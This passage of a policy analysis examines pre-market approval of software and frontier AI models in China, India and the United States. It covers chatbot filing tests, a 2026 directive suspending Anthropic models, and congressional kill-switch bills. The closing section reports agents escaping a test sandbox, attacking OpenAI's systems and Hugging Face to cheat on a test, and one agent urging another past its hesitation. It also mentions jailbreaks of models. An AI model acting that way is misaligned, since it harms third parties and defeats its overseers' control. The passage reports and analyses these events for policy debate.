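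Under the measures, nobody could sell a software product in China unless it was on the register. Companies also could not sell software that infringed intellectual property, carried a virus, might endanger a computer system, contained state-banned content, or broke Chinese software standards.

Provincial authorities registered domestic products. The ministry kept a record of them and authorised laboratories to test software. In Beijing, the producer or developer applied to a "software enterprise recognition institution", and registration lasted five years, according to China Law & Practice's *Beijing Municipality Administration of the Recognition of Software Enterprises* (2001).

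On paper, this rule comes closer than French encryption law to meeting all five conditions for a precedent, because it plainly covered general-purpose software. The main doubt is whether a public authority made the real decision or left it to the recognition institutions. If the text of a law is enough to establish a precedent, the claim of "never" is very probably false.

In practice the rule may have mattered much less. Pirated software was on sale all over China at the time, so officials can't have enforced the ban very strictly. Registration also helped domestic companies claim tax breaks, which probably motivated them more than safety did. One stated purpose of the measures was to help the software industry grow.

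The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology's *Administrative Measures for Software Products* (2009) replaced the earlier text on 10 April 2009 and kept much the same scope. WIPO, the UN's intellectual property agency, mentions a registration requirement in its note on the new version, *Measures of February 4, 2009, for Administrative of Software Products* (2009). It is less certain that selling unregistered software remained illegal after that date. Registration ended in February 2015 with the State Council's *国务院关于取消和调整一批行政审批项目等事项的决定* (2015), which cancelled or delegated dozens of administrative approvals.

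In January 2000, before the software measures appeared, a separate Chinese rule began requiring companies and individuals to register encryption products and get permission to use them. In March, Webster (2000) reported in *Reuters* that many executives feared a ban on foreign encryption would follow. Microsoft's regional director then said that the information ministry and the State Encryption Management Commission had approved every version of Windows 2000 for sale, according to China Daily's *China approves Microsoft Windows 2000* (2003). The commission soon explained that the rules covered only products whose core function was encryption, which excluded Windows and browsers.

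### The sales licence for security products

China's Ministry of Public Security ran a stricter system. From December 1997, a company needed a licence to sell hardware or software designed to protect computer systems, such as firewalls and antivirus programs. An authorised laboratory tested the product, and the ministry then decided whether to issue a licence, which lasted two years.

The Chinese government stopped issuing the licences on 1 July 2023 under *关于调整网络安全专用产品安全管理有关事项的公告* (2023), an announcement that the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, issued with four other agencies. Companies could keep selling products under existing licences until these expired. Security products on an official list must now pass certification or testing by a qualified body before sale. One aim of the change was to avoid repeated testing, according to SESEC, a European project that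 follows Chinese standards.

The list that took effect in July 2023 has 38 types of product, including some powerful general-purpose hardware. The Cyberspace Administration of China's *关于调整《网络关键设备和网络安全专用产品目录》的公告* (2023) covers rack servers with at least eight processors, 14 cores per processor and 256 gigabytes of memory. Thresholds like these will probably become outdated, much as the American limits on supercomputer exports did.

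The sales licence was real pre-market approval and lasted more than 25 years. But a firewall has a specific function, so the licence fits the opponents' account of history better than software registration does.

### Who has to file a chatbot

In July 2023 the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) and six other agencies issued the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, which took effect on 15 August. The measures apply to services that generate text, images, audio or video for the public in mainland China. If a service has "public opinion attributes or social mobilization capability", its provider must carry out a security assessment and file details of its algorithm with the authorities. The phrase comes from older internet rules and in practice covers almost any public chatbot.

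What a company has to do depends on how it uses a model:

| Use of the model | Procedure |
|---|---|
| A company offers the Chinese public a chatbot built on its own model | Full filing, with provincial and national review |
| A company builds a public app on a model that another company has already filed | Usually a lighter registration with the provincial office |
| A bank uses a model only for its own staff | None under the Interim Measures |
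| A laboratory trains a model for research and does not offer it to the public | None under the Interim Measures |

The Interim Measures say very little about how the review works. Most of the procedure comes from application forms, technical standards and instructions from local CAC offices. For a company with its own model, it runs roughly as follows:

1. The company tests its model, training data and filters, and writes a security assessment.
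2. It sends the assessment to the CAC office in its province, along with its user agreement, its instructions to the people who label training data, its list of blocked keywords and its test questions. It also gives officials access to the model.
3. Provincial officials check the documents and put their own questions to the model. They may send the application back for changes.
4. If they are satisfied, they pass the application to the CAC in Beijing, which does its own review.
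5. The CAC accepts the filing and the service gets a number, which the company must display to users.

Baidu, the search company, showed its Ernie Bot in March 2023 but at first offered it only to invited users and businesses. It opened the chatbot to everyone on 31 August, when the first group of companies cleared the new procedure.

Companies typically wait several months for approval. In July 2024 the Financial Times reported that an AI company in Hangzhou failed its first attempt and got no clear explanation. Its staff asked people at other companies what to change, and the model passed on the second try.

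The Interim Measures set no deadline for this review and provide no formal refusal or appeal. Officials can keep asking for changes or not issue a number, and the company cannot properly launch in the meantime. If it launches anyway, the authorities can order it to suspend the service. Local officials in Chongqing, for example, have acted against small websites that offered access to ChatGPT without a security assessment.

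The CAC counted 302 filed services at the end of 2024, 238 of which had completed filing that year. Local offices had also registered 105 apps and features built on filed models. By November 2025 the number of filed services had passed 600. These are counts of services, not of separate frontier models, and many of the services are narrow tools for customer service, education or law.

### What the tests measure

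The main technical document for the assessment is TC260-003, which China's national cybersecurity standards committee published in February 2024. It lists 31 risks in five groups:

- content that violates "core socialist values", such as calls to overthrow the political system;
- discrimination;
- commercial misconduct, such as revealing trade secrets;
- violations of other people's rights, including privacy;
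- inaccurate or unreliable answers in services that need high reliability, such as medical information.

The company has to prepare at least 2,000 test questions that cover all 31 risks. It also needs at least 500 questions that the model should refuse and another 500 that it should answer. A separate list of at least 10,000 keywords helps to filter out unacceptable material. The company then takes samples and checks them against fixed pass marks:

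| What the company checks | Minimum sample | Pass mark | Failures allowed in the smallest sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data, read by people | 4,000 items | 96% acceptable | 160 |
| Training data, screened by software | 10% of the data | 98% acceptable | 2% of the sample |
| Answers to the test questions | 1,000 questions | 90% acceptable | 100 |
| Questions the model should refuse | 300 questions | At least 95% refused | 15 answered |
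| Questions the model should answer | 300 questions | No more than 5% refused | 15 refused |

The company must check the answers by human review, by keyword and with a classifier (software that sorts text into categories), using at least 1,000 questions for each method. Before collecting training data from a source, it must also sample that source, and it cannot use the source if more than 5% of the material is illegal or harmful.

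The limit on refusals stops a developer from passing with a chatbot that avoids politics altogether, because the questions a model should answer include ones about China's political system, history, culture and ethnic groups. The developer therefore has to teach the model what answers officials accept, which is harder than blocking a list of words.

In November 2025 a national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, succeeded TC260-003 and kept most of its tests and figures. Both documents are formally voluntary, but a company that ignored them would struggle to persuade the CAC that its assessment was adequate.

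### Approval or filing?

The case for calling the procedure pre-market approval rests on how it works in practice. A government agency examines a general-purpose chatbot and keeps it off the home market until the agency is satisfied. Officials question the model itself, and a developer cannot avoid the review by claiming no particular purpose for the model, as it could under American device law. On this reading, the procedure meets all five conditions.

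The other reading starts with Chinese law, which distinguishes the procedure, *bei'an* ("filing for the record"), from a licence. The Administrative Licensing Law bars ministries and agencies from creating new licences through their own rules, and the Interim Measures are such rules. The agencies also narrowed their plans after public comment. Their April 2023 draft would have required companies to ensure that generated content was true and accurate, and it lacked the final version's clear exemption for research and internal use.

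Like Chinese media controls, the filing procedure applies to services that can influence the public, regardless of how capable the model is. A company can train an extremely powerful model and use it internally without filing, but it needs a filing number to offer even a modest chatbot to the public. The measures also don't clearly cover developers that only publish a model's weights for others to download.

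The procedure's legal name should not matter much if companies have to wait for an answer and officials can withhold it. By that standard, China requires pre-market approval of public chatbots. The second reading is right that officials are approving a service and the content it produces. China does not license the development of frontier models, and its system would miss many of the dangers that American and European proposals are meant to address.

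Still, the Chinese system is good evidence that pre-launch approval is feasible. Officials have handled hundreds of applications, and companies can consult a written standard to see roughly what to test. Chinese developers have kept releasing strong models, including DeepSeek's R1 in January 2025, so months of review evidently did not stop the industry. Review may still have hindered developers considerably, since nobody can count the products that companies delayed, weakened or never started because of it.

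The CAC also has an easier job than a safety regulator would. Officials can read an answer about Tiananmen Square and decide at once whether they accept it. To find out whether a model can plan a cyberattack, they would need experts, realistic tests and some assurance that the developer had found the best way to bring out the model's abilities. An opaque process with no right of appeal is also quick to set up, but most democracies would not accept one for deciding what people can read.

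The system does much less to address safety. An average pass mark of 90% may be reasonable for rude or biased answers, but it would be a strange standard for instructions on making a biological weapon, where even one useful answer could be dangerous. TC260-003 warns developers about models that might deceive people, copy themselves or help make biological and chemical weapons, but it sets no test for any of these risks.

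Some evidence suggests that models from companies inside this system can be easy to misuse. In September 2025 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government body, reported that DeepSeek's R1-0528 complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests when testers used a common technique for getting around safeguards, compared with 8% for the American models tested. The testers ran downloaded weights without the filters in DeepSeek's own service, and the US government has an interest in making Chinese models look bad. The result doesn't show that the Chinese review failed at its job, but passing that review is clearly weak evidence that a model is hard to misuse.

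### India's two-week requirement

On 1 March 2024, India's Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology sent an advisory to online platforms. It said that anyone offering "under-testing" or "unreliable" AI models to users in India would need the government's explicit permission and would have to label the output as possibly wrong. The ministry suggested a pop-up to inform users of this. Platforms also had to prevent bias and threats to the integrity of elections, mark synthetic media so that people could trace it, and report back within 15 days.

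The advisory came a week or so after a public row over Google's Gemini. A user had asked the chatbot whether Prime Minister Narendra Modi was a fascist, and a minister said its answer broke Indian law. A general election was due to begin in April.

AI companies and investors objected quickly. Aravind Srinivas, chief executive of the AI search company Perplexity, called the advisory a bad move by India, and Martin Casado of a16z called it a travesty. Indian start-up founders worried that only large companies had the resources to wait for permission. Lawyers and digital rights groups questioned whether the ministry had the legal power to require permission, since India's information technology law contains no licensing scheme for AI models.

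On 4 March the minister of state for the department, Rajeev Chandrasekhar, said the permission requirement was meant for large platforms, not start-ups, but the advisory made no exception for start-ups. It also did not define "unreliable", a word that fits every language model to some degree, and gave no tests, application form or deadline for a decision.

On 15 March the ministry issued a replacement that dropped the permission requirement and the 15-day report. It kept the labels for unreliable models, the suggested pop-up, the marking of synthetic media and the warnings about bias and elections. A company could therefore release an under-tested model as long as it told users about the risk.

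Opponents of licensing can cite India as a government that tried approval and gave up almost at once. The episode is a poor test of whether approval can work, because the ministry never set up a procedure that a company could follow. It is better evidence about the politics, since a vague demand with doubtful legal backing lasted only 14 days when directed at an industry that India wanted to attract. In November 2025 the ministry published AI governance guidelines in which it relied mainly on existing laws and saw no need for a separate AI law at that stage.

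## Did the United States begin to approve frontier models in 2026?

India announced a permission requirement and dropped it within two weeks. The United States began by disclaiming any mandatory licensing of AI models, in an executive order that President Trump signed on 2 June 2026. Ten days later, his administration sent Anthropic a directive that led the company to switch off its most advanced models for every customer. Two weeks after that, OpenAI held back a new model at the government's request.

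No federal law required a developer to get permission before releasing a model. But for part of the summer, two leading developers kept their newest models from the general public because officials wanted them to. Some critics call this de facto licensing, while the administration calls its system voluntary.

### An order that disclaimed licensing

The government had been testing frontier models under agreements with their developers since 2024. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department office that tested DeepSeek's models, began with OpenAI and Anthropic and added Google, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026 (Tillipman, *‘Voluntary’ Until the Government Is Your Customer*, 2026). By then it had completed more than 40 assessments, some on unreleased models.

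The White House planned to go further with an executive order, and invited technology executives to the Oval Office for the signing. It cancelled the ceremony hours beforehand, reportedly after phone calls from David Sacks, the former White House AI and crypto czar, and other technology leaders. The most prominent objection was that the order would slow American companies in their race with China, but some critics also feared that a voluntary review would become a licensing requirement. Twelve days later Trump signed a version that cut the government's early access to a model from 90 days to 30.

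Executive Order 14409, which the public can read in full in the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, gave officials 60 days to set up classified tests and design a voluntary framework with developers. The arrangement has three parts:

1. Officials test a model's ability to find and exploit security flaws. The director of the NSA decides whether it passes a classified threshold and counts as a "covered frontier model".
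2. The developer gives the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners.
3. The government and the developer choose those partners together, so that organisations such as power companies can strengthen their defences early.

The 30 days are counted back from the model's release to partners, not its public release. A developer that planned to give its model to a group of banks on 1 October could give the government access from 1 September. The order sets no date for public release and doesn't require an official to approve or reject it. It also covers only cyber capabilities, the danger Hassett had talked about, so a model good at designing biological viruses but poor at hacking would fall outside it.

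Section 3(c) states that nothing in the section authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. This limit is narrower than it seems because it applies only to section 3, and section 5 preserves every power that agencies already have under other laws. These include the power to control exports, which the government once used on browsers with strong encryption.

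OpenAI and Anthropic both welcomed the order. Tillipman points out that agreeing to a voluntary system is a good way to argue against a mandatory one, and that the companies could expect to help write the voluntary terms. They also wanted government contracts. Earlier in the year, after a contract dispute with Anthropic, the administration had labelled the company a supply chain risk and told agencies to stop using its technology. A court temporarily blocked both measures, but other developers had seen how the administration could respond to a company that defied it.

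### The directive on Fable 5 and Mythos 5

According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the company received a government letter on 12 June ordering it to suspend access to two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic is an interested party, and the letter is not public. In *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, Adam Conner, who runs technology policy at the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, identifies the Commerce Department as the agency that imposed the controls.

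According to Anthropic, the directive covered only foreign nationals, but the company disabled both models for everyone, saying this was necessary to ensure compliance. Presumably it could not quickly tell which users were foreign. In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, the law firm Greenberg Traurig advised AI developers and their customers to consider whether they now need a way to check users' nationality. A company that had one might be able to keep serving Americans under a similar order.

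Anthropic said the letter gave no details of the security concern. The company understood that somebody had shown officials a "jailbreak", a way around Fable 5's safeguards, that essentially consisted of asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws. In the demonstration Anthropic reviewed, the model had found a few minor, previously known vulnerabilities. The company said other public models could find them without a jailbreak.

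If this is right, the government forced a widely used product off the market over a weakness that probably no developer can rule out. Anthropic argued that applying the same standard to everyone would essentially stop all new frontier models. However, officials may have had classified reasons they did not share, and Anthropic had a strong commercial interest in playing down the flaw. Anthropic also acknowledged that somebody would probably eventually find a far more general jailbreak.

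Anthropic said it had worked with the US government and others to test Fable's safeguards in the weeks before launch. Some officials had therefore examined the model before its release, but the government did not stop it until afterwards. A formal approval would at least have given Anthropic a decision to cite, although regulators can usually withdraw an approval when new evidence appears.

The administration lifted the controls on 30 June and access returned the next day, according to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* (2026). Conner, one of the administration's sharper critics, accepts that the controls may have been legitimate and that another president might have done something similar. He objects mainly to the secrecy and to giving such power to an administration that was already fighting Anthropic in court.

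### OpenAI waits for a green light

OpenAI had GPT-5.6 ready while the controls on Anthropic were still in force. On 26 June it released the model only to a small group of trusted partners and told the government who they were. OpenAI said in its announcement, which Conner quotes, that it was limiting the launch at the government's request. Altman called this "bad news" and said the company had been planning an open launch.

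According to Conner, Axios reported on 8 July that the administration had given OpenAI "the green light for a broad launch". The wait had lasted 12 days. Axios's phrase "green light" could mean that the administration made a formal decision, or only that an official told OpenAI the request no longer applied.

The limited launch closely resembled the order's plan for trusted partners, but officials did not finish the framework until about five weeks later. OpenAI was therefore responding to a particular request, with no settled procedure to follow.

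### A framework the public cannot read

Officials met their deadline of 1 August. Constantin (2026) reported in *The White House says its AI framework is done* that the White House then declined to reveal what the framework contained, who had seen it or when companies would start using it. In September a coalition of groups from the left and right asked for it to be published. Stan (2026) reported in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that large companies had read the framework, while the White House had largely left open-source developers out of the preview.

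The framework was still secret on 13 October, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) listed some of what outsiders could not find out, including which models the framework covered and whether participating developers could still share models with foreign governments. The second question matters to companies that also work with foreign testers, such as Anthropic, which had tested Fable's safeguards with the UK's AI Security Institute.

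Tillipman accepts that officials should hide the test questions and scoring methods, because developers would otherwise tune their models to pass. She objects to hiding the standard and to the lack of any way to challenge a decision. The order gives a developer no right to see the assessment of its model and no remedy if it thinks the NSA is wrong. By contrast, vendors could read the criteria in the NSA's Orange Book, although their meaning was disputed for years.

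Tillipman would rather have CAISI run a public standard, with approved outside testers, and let the NSA supply the classified details of the threat. But soon after Trump signed the order, administration officials reportedly told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments while they implemented the order.

### Voluntary review or de facto licensing?

When Trump signed the order, Dean Ball, who advised the Trump White House on AI in 2025, argued that its voluntary programme was a "de facto involuntary licensing/preapproval regime". On 26 June, in the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026), he wrote that events had proved him right. Conner, from the other side of politics, agrees. He concedes that no single step created a licence but thinks the steps together did, because officials now set the standard for new models and decide who gets them early and when the public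 can have them.

The administration's side of the argument rests on the text of the order, which lets developers decline to take part and attaches no penalty if they do. OpenAI agreed to a request. Later actions also fit the official description fairly well. On 29 September six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page document that Trump presented as "self-policing", according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). At a meeting on 3 December the companies agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of the year and to have minimum internal controls in place by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). The accord does not require companies to wait for an official's decision before a launch.

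The two sides mainly disagree about whether a developer can refuse in practice. If OpenAI had launched GPT-5.6 openly on 26 June, the Commerce Department could have sent it the same kind of letter it had sent Anthropic two weeks earlier. OpenAI would have known this without being told. Conner reasonably infers that the Anthropic directive was an implicit threat to every later model, but nobody has published what officials said to OpenAI. The company might also have agreed because it shared the security concern or wanted good relations with an important customer.

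Tillipman thinks the lasting pressure will come from government contracts. An agency could start by preferring suppliers whose models have gone through the review, then make the review a condition of bidding. FedRAMP, the federal scheme for checking the security of cloud services, developed similarly. It began as guidance to agencies and became a practical requirement for selling to them before Congress wrote it into law. Large contractors would probably pass the requirement on to the AI developers that supply them. But this would still be a procurement rule, so a developer that didn't want federal business, directly or through its customers, could sell to everyone else without a review.

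"Licensing" is a slightly odd word for what happened, because Ball also complained that nobody, apparently including the administration, knew what a developer had to do to get a licence. Someone who applies for a pilot's licence can find out what the test involves. A developer in China may wait months for an unexplained answer, but it can read a standard that lists pass marks. In June the American government seems to have acted more like a worried official with emergency powers than a regulator with a procedure.

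It is also unclear how often officials have stepped in. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation claims in *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* that the administration is "regularly preventing frontier model releases". The two best-documented interventions, against Anthropic and OpenAI, both date from June, and one came after release. They show that officials can delay a model, but two cases in one month do not establish a regular practice.

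Against the five conditions, the three measures score as follows:

| Condition | Order 14409 | Directive on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Delay of GPT-5.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A public authority decides | Only whether a model is "covered" | Yes | It made a request and OpenAI agreed |
| Before release | Yes | No | Yes, before the broad release |
| Power to refuse | No | Yes, under export law | Not formally |
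| General-purpose software itself | Yes, if frontier models count as such | Yes, on the same assumption | Yes, on the same assumption |
| Home market | Yes | Only foreign nationals in law, everyone in practice | Yes |

None of the measures meets all five. The directive and the delay together come closest, because the government could have used its power under export law if OpenAI had refused. But that power would have applied only to foreign nationals, and the government would have had to hope that OpenAI, like Anthropic, couldn't separate them from its American users.

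Opponents of licensing can still point out that no American law requires approval of general-purpose software before its domestic release. But they can't easily argue that the government intervenes only after someone misuses a product, because the Anthropic directive, according to the company, followed a demonstration of what Fable 5 could do, not an attack using it.

### Bills that would let the government stop a model

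By the autumn, Congress had several proposals before it that would give the government explicit power to stop a dangerous model. Most would still let a developer launch a model without first getting the government's approval.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), written by Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, is one of the main bills. Its text dates from 22 July. The bill would require developers to report serious incidents and accept independent audits. It would also let the Secretary of Commerce issue an emergency order to suspend or restrict a model's development, release or internal use if the model "presents an imminent catastrophic risk", as Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) explains.

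The FRONTIER Act would have a new Under Secretary of Commerce license and oversee the organisations that audit developers' work, according to the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026). The Foundation for American Innovation's *The FRONTIER Act Is Congress's Best* adds that these auditors would judge whether the very largest developers' safety practices were adequate. Other large developers would need certification only that they followed the safety framework they had chosen. An auditor could therefore find fault with a company's practices without deciding whether a particular model may go on sale.

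The AI Kill Switch Act, from the Democrat Ted Lieu and the Republican Nathaniel Moran, would instead give the power to the Department of Homeland Security. Companies would have to maintain the ability to shut down their systems and would have to report serious incidents within 15 days. The department could then order a slowdown or shutdown, and companies that defied an emergency order could be fined up to $20 million a day. These details come from Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026).

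The bill's limits make it a poor tool for controlling launches. It covers systems that cost more than $100 million in computing to train, but only if an operator that offers the system to others earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. As described, the bill would normally not cover a new model on the day it came out. Lieu and Moran introduced it on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed that an agent built on its models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The bill might not have applied even to this breach, which prompted it, because the breach began during an internal test and involved an unreleased model. The bill covers only systems that companies offer to others and incidents outside structured testing.

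Senator John Kennedy, a Republican, proposed a kill switch that companies would control themselves. *Congress' AI safety window is closing* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported in September that Kennedy thought a broader AI bill would be impossible before the midterms. The Senate draft with a power to block emerged the same month, and The News International links it to Senators John Thune, Amy Klobuchar and Ted Cruz. The draft may be no closer to approval than the FRONTIER Act.

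Under Anthropic's October draft bill, a model could be stopped only if it risked causing more than $1 billion in damage, or killing or badly hurting more than 50 people. The harm would have to be foreseeable and imminent, and result from a cyberattack, a biological weapon or a model escaping its developer's control. Outside evaluators would have 72 hours to report such a risk to the Commerce Department, which would then have to ask a federal judge in Washington to suspend the model. Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill*, relaying a Politico report, adds that no other federal agency could halt a model on its own.

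Anthropic has an obvious interest in these limits. By Anthropic's account, the Fable 5 jailbreak involved a few known, minor flaws. If so, the government could not have met the draft's threshold in June. Under the draft, the Commerce Department also could not have acted without a judge. Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic proposes federal AI safety law to Congress* reports that Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI called the draft "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act.

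The FRONTIER Act's standard of imminent catastrophic risk also looks higher than the one officials applied to Fable 5, if Anthropic described the evidence fairly. The bills would thus give the power to stop a model a firmer legal basis, but make it harder to use than the export controls were in June. The higher standard would matter much less if Congress let the government keep using export law instead.

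Other proposals come nearer to making developers wait:

| Proposal | What happens before release | Can anyone refuse? |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | The developer reports on the model | Only in an emergency, by order of the Secretary of Commerce |
| AI Kill Switch Act | The developer builds in a way to shut the system down | No, the power follows an incident |
| Anthropic's draft | The developer tests the model and has regular outside evaluations | Only in an emergency, by order of a judge |
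| OpenAI's June proposal | CAISI evaluates the model | No |
| Hawley and Blumenthal's 2025 bill | The developer submits the model to the Energy Department | Yes |

The OpenAI entry comes from *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan 2026), an analysis for the Institute for Security and Technology. OpenAI proposed a mandatory evaluation that the evaluator could not use to block a release. This would make CAISI's existing tests a legal requirement and give officials time to warn a developer or seek an emergency order.

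A bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would go further than requiring approval. It would ban the release of superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until Congress sets up a federal agency to deal with the dangers. Its definition of superintelligence includes the ability to speed up AI research and to break into secured systems, so the bill could affect models much less advanced than the word suggests.

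### The new Congress

The midterm elections in November made federal rules on frontier models more likely, though not necessarily pre-market approval. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats won at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. Democrats take control of both chambers in January 2027.

Most bills need 60 Senate votes to overcome a filibuster, so the Democrats would need only four Republicans if they stayed united. Overriding a presidential veto takes 67 senators and 290 representatives, according to Wiblin's *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*. On the early December figures, the Democrats would need 11 Republicans in the Senate and about 31 in the House to reach those totals. Wiblin, who wants strong rules, thinks a bill could get 60 Senate votes but would probably have to be much weaker to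 survive a veto. Londono (2026), writing for the libertarian Cato Institute in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, welcomes the same obstacle as a chance for lighter regulation.

Democrats also differ on licensing, according to the National Law Review's *Blue Wave, New AI Rules?*, and their proposals range from federal technical standards to a charter for AI companies like the ones banks need. A charter would approve the company instead of each model. Maria Cantwell, who is likely to chair the Senate Commerce Committee, has called for enforceable standards and independent audits before release. Her plan could resemble the EU's outside assessment of firewalls more than the FDA's approval of drugs, depending on who does the audits and what happens if a model fails.

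Politico reported in November that Trahan was already rewriting the FRONTIER Act, a House bill, and might proceed without Obernolte. Her new version would keep stricter state laws in force and require audits of AI systems that help build their successors. On 19 November Jacobs, Maloy and Beyer, two Democrats and a Republican, published the outline of another bill, the SAFE AI Act. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026) describes a "targeted emergency authority" to stop models that pose a serious and immediate danger.

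Lieu wants Congress to pass his Kill Switch Act before the new members arrive, but on 26 November it was still in committee. Even if every bill fails, Democratic committee chairs can issue subpoenas from January. Conner has asked for hearings on the treatment of Anthropic and OpenAI. Committees could demand the letter about Fable 5, the text of the framework and whatever officials told OpenAI before it limited the launch of GPT-5.6.

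## Do frontier models resemble safety-critical products or general information technology?

The American measures of 2026 are relevant to the approval of general-purpose software only if frontier models belong in that category. These models meet the usual definition, but governments' reasons for not requiring approval of spreadsheets and browsers may not apply to them.

No regulator seems to have published the reasons as a policy, but four are fairly easy to reconstruct:

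- Nobody can name the hazard in a general-purpose program until someone chooses a use for it.
- A person usually sees the program's output and decides what to do with it before it can hurt anyone.
- The maker can fix faults after release.
- Software has many makers and costs nothing to copy, so a licensing system would be slow to run and easy to get around.

### Naming the hazard in advance

In *Building Safe Software*, Nancy Leveson (1986) described a system as safety-critical if a failure while it is running can kill or injure people, damage property or harm the environment. She added that computers "are not inherently unsafe". Leveson, who has studied software in dangerous machinery for about four decades, argues that safety is a property of the whole system, not of the software in it. Code can cause a fire or explosion only by sending signals to something else, such as a rocket engine,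 so an engineer cannot tell from the code alone whether it is safe.

Ariane 4, a European rocket, flew safely with a program that tracked its position and motion. Engineers reused the program in Ariane 5, which gained horizontal speed much faster. On Ariane 5's first flight, in June 1996, one number grew too large for the program to handle, and the rocket broke up about 40 seconds after launch. An inspector who examined the program before anyone planned Ariane 5 would have had little reason to reject it.

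Device and aviation regulators apply a similar principle when they assess software as part of a product. The principle also suits most uses of frontier models. Developers don't sell these models for a fixed task, and using one to draft a letter or plan a holiday is about as dangerous as using a word processor.

Hacking fits the comparison with general information technology less easily. An attacker doesn't need physical equipment such as a rocket, only a connection to other people's computers, and many organisations run the same few operating systems and browsers. A developer can therefore describe the danger without knowing what work its customers do.

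According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), a model reaches the company's "Critical" level for cybersecurity if it can find unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems and turn them into working attacks without human help. A model also reaches that level if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets when given only a general goal. On 1 September, OpenAI announced that GPT-6 Astra was the first model to get this rating. The company used its own scale and relied heavily on its own tests. It may benefit from advertising a powerful product, but it also delayed parts of Astra's development and release while it strengthened its protections.

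The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, has independently measured their hacking ability. One of its tests, The Last Ones, simulates a 32-step attack on a company network, from initial reconnaissance to full takeover. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete it. In April 2026, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reported that Anthropic's Mythos Preview was the first model to complete every step. In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* gave results for a newer version of Mythos Preview and for GPT-5.5. In December, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* described a harder test, with stronger security and no deliberately planted attack route.

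| Reported in 2026 | Model | Simulated network | Successful attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| April | Mythos Preview | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 |
| May | Mythos Preview, newer version | The Last Ones | 6 of 10 |
| May | GPT-5.5 | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 |
| December | GPT-5.6 Sol | Zero Energy | None |
| December | GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra | Zero Energy | Every completed attempt |

The Last Ones was an easy target in some respects. Its network was small and weakly defended, the model began with access to it, and nobody was watching for intruders. Zero Energy removed some of these advantages. AISI spent five months building it, and models solved it the first time the institute used it, according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026). A typical successful attempt by GPT-6.2 Astra took about 15 hours and cost $168.

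Zero Energy still had no human defenders, and AISI switched off the models' safeguards. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) adds that the network, unlike those of most companies, was small and used no cloud services, and that a setup mistake gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* quotes a warning from Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre that the result does not prove AI can reliably break into any well-protected organisation. AISI nonetheless regards the result as a minimum measure of the models' ability, since better tools or a larger budget could improve their performance.

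Someone who shares Leveson's view could say that the danger came from the setup, because AISI connected the models to a network, gave them a target and removed their safeguards. That is true, but developers now sell much of this setup as agents, which are models that carry out a series of actions with tools such as a web browser. If safety is a property of the whole system, a regulator has good reason to examine an agent together with its tools and safeguards. The systems view is therefore a much weaker objection to judging the products developers release than to judging a model on its own.

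### Acting without a person

If a spreadsheet miscalculates a drug dose, a nurse may notice before giving the injection. Chatbot users can also check the answers they get, although many don't. But an AI agent may take hundreds of steps before anyone looks at what it has done.

The July break-in at Hugging Face is the clearest example so far. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company was testing several models' hacking skills in an environment it had meant to cut off from the internet. The agents got out, broke into parts of OpenAI's own research systems and then attacked Hugging Face, where they ran code on dozens of servers and obtained a limited amount of private data. Their main aim was apparently to cheat on the test. At one point an agent paused because it recognised it should not harm real infrastructure, and another agent told it to go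 ahead.

OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot" and said that agents can now take "dangerous actions that no human directed". Its monitoring did not raise the alarm until 19 July, three days after Hugging Face publicly disclosed a break-in. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that the company had missed several earlier signs that its models were escaping their test environments. People were nominally in charge throughout, but for several days none of them stopped the agents from causing damage.

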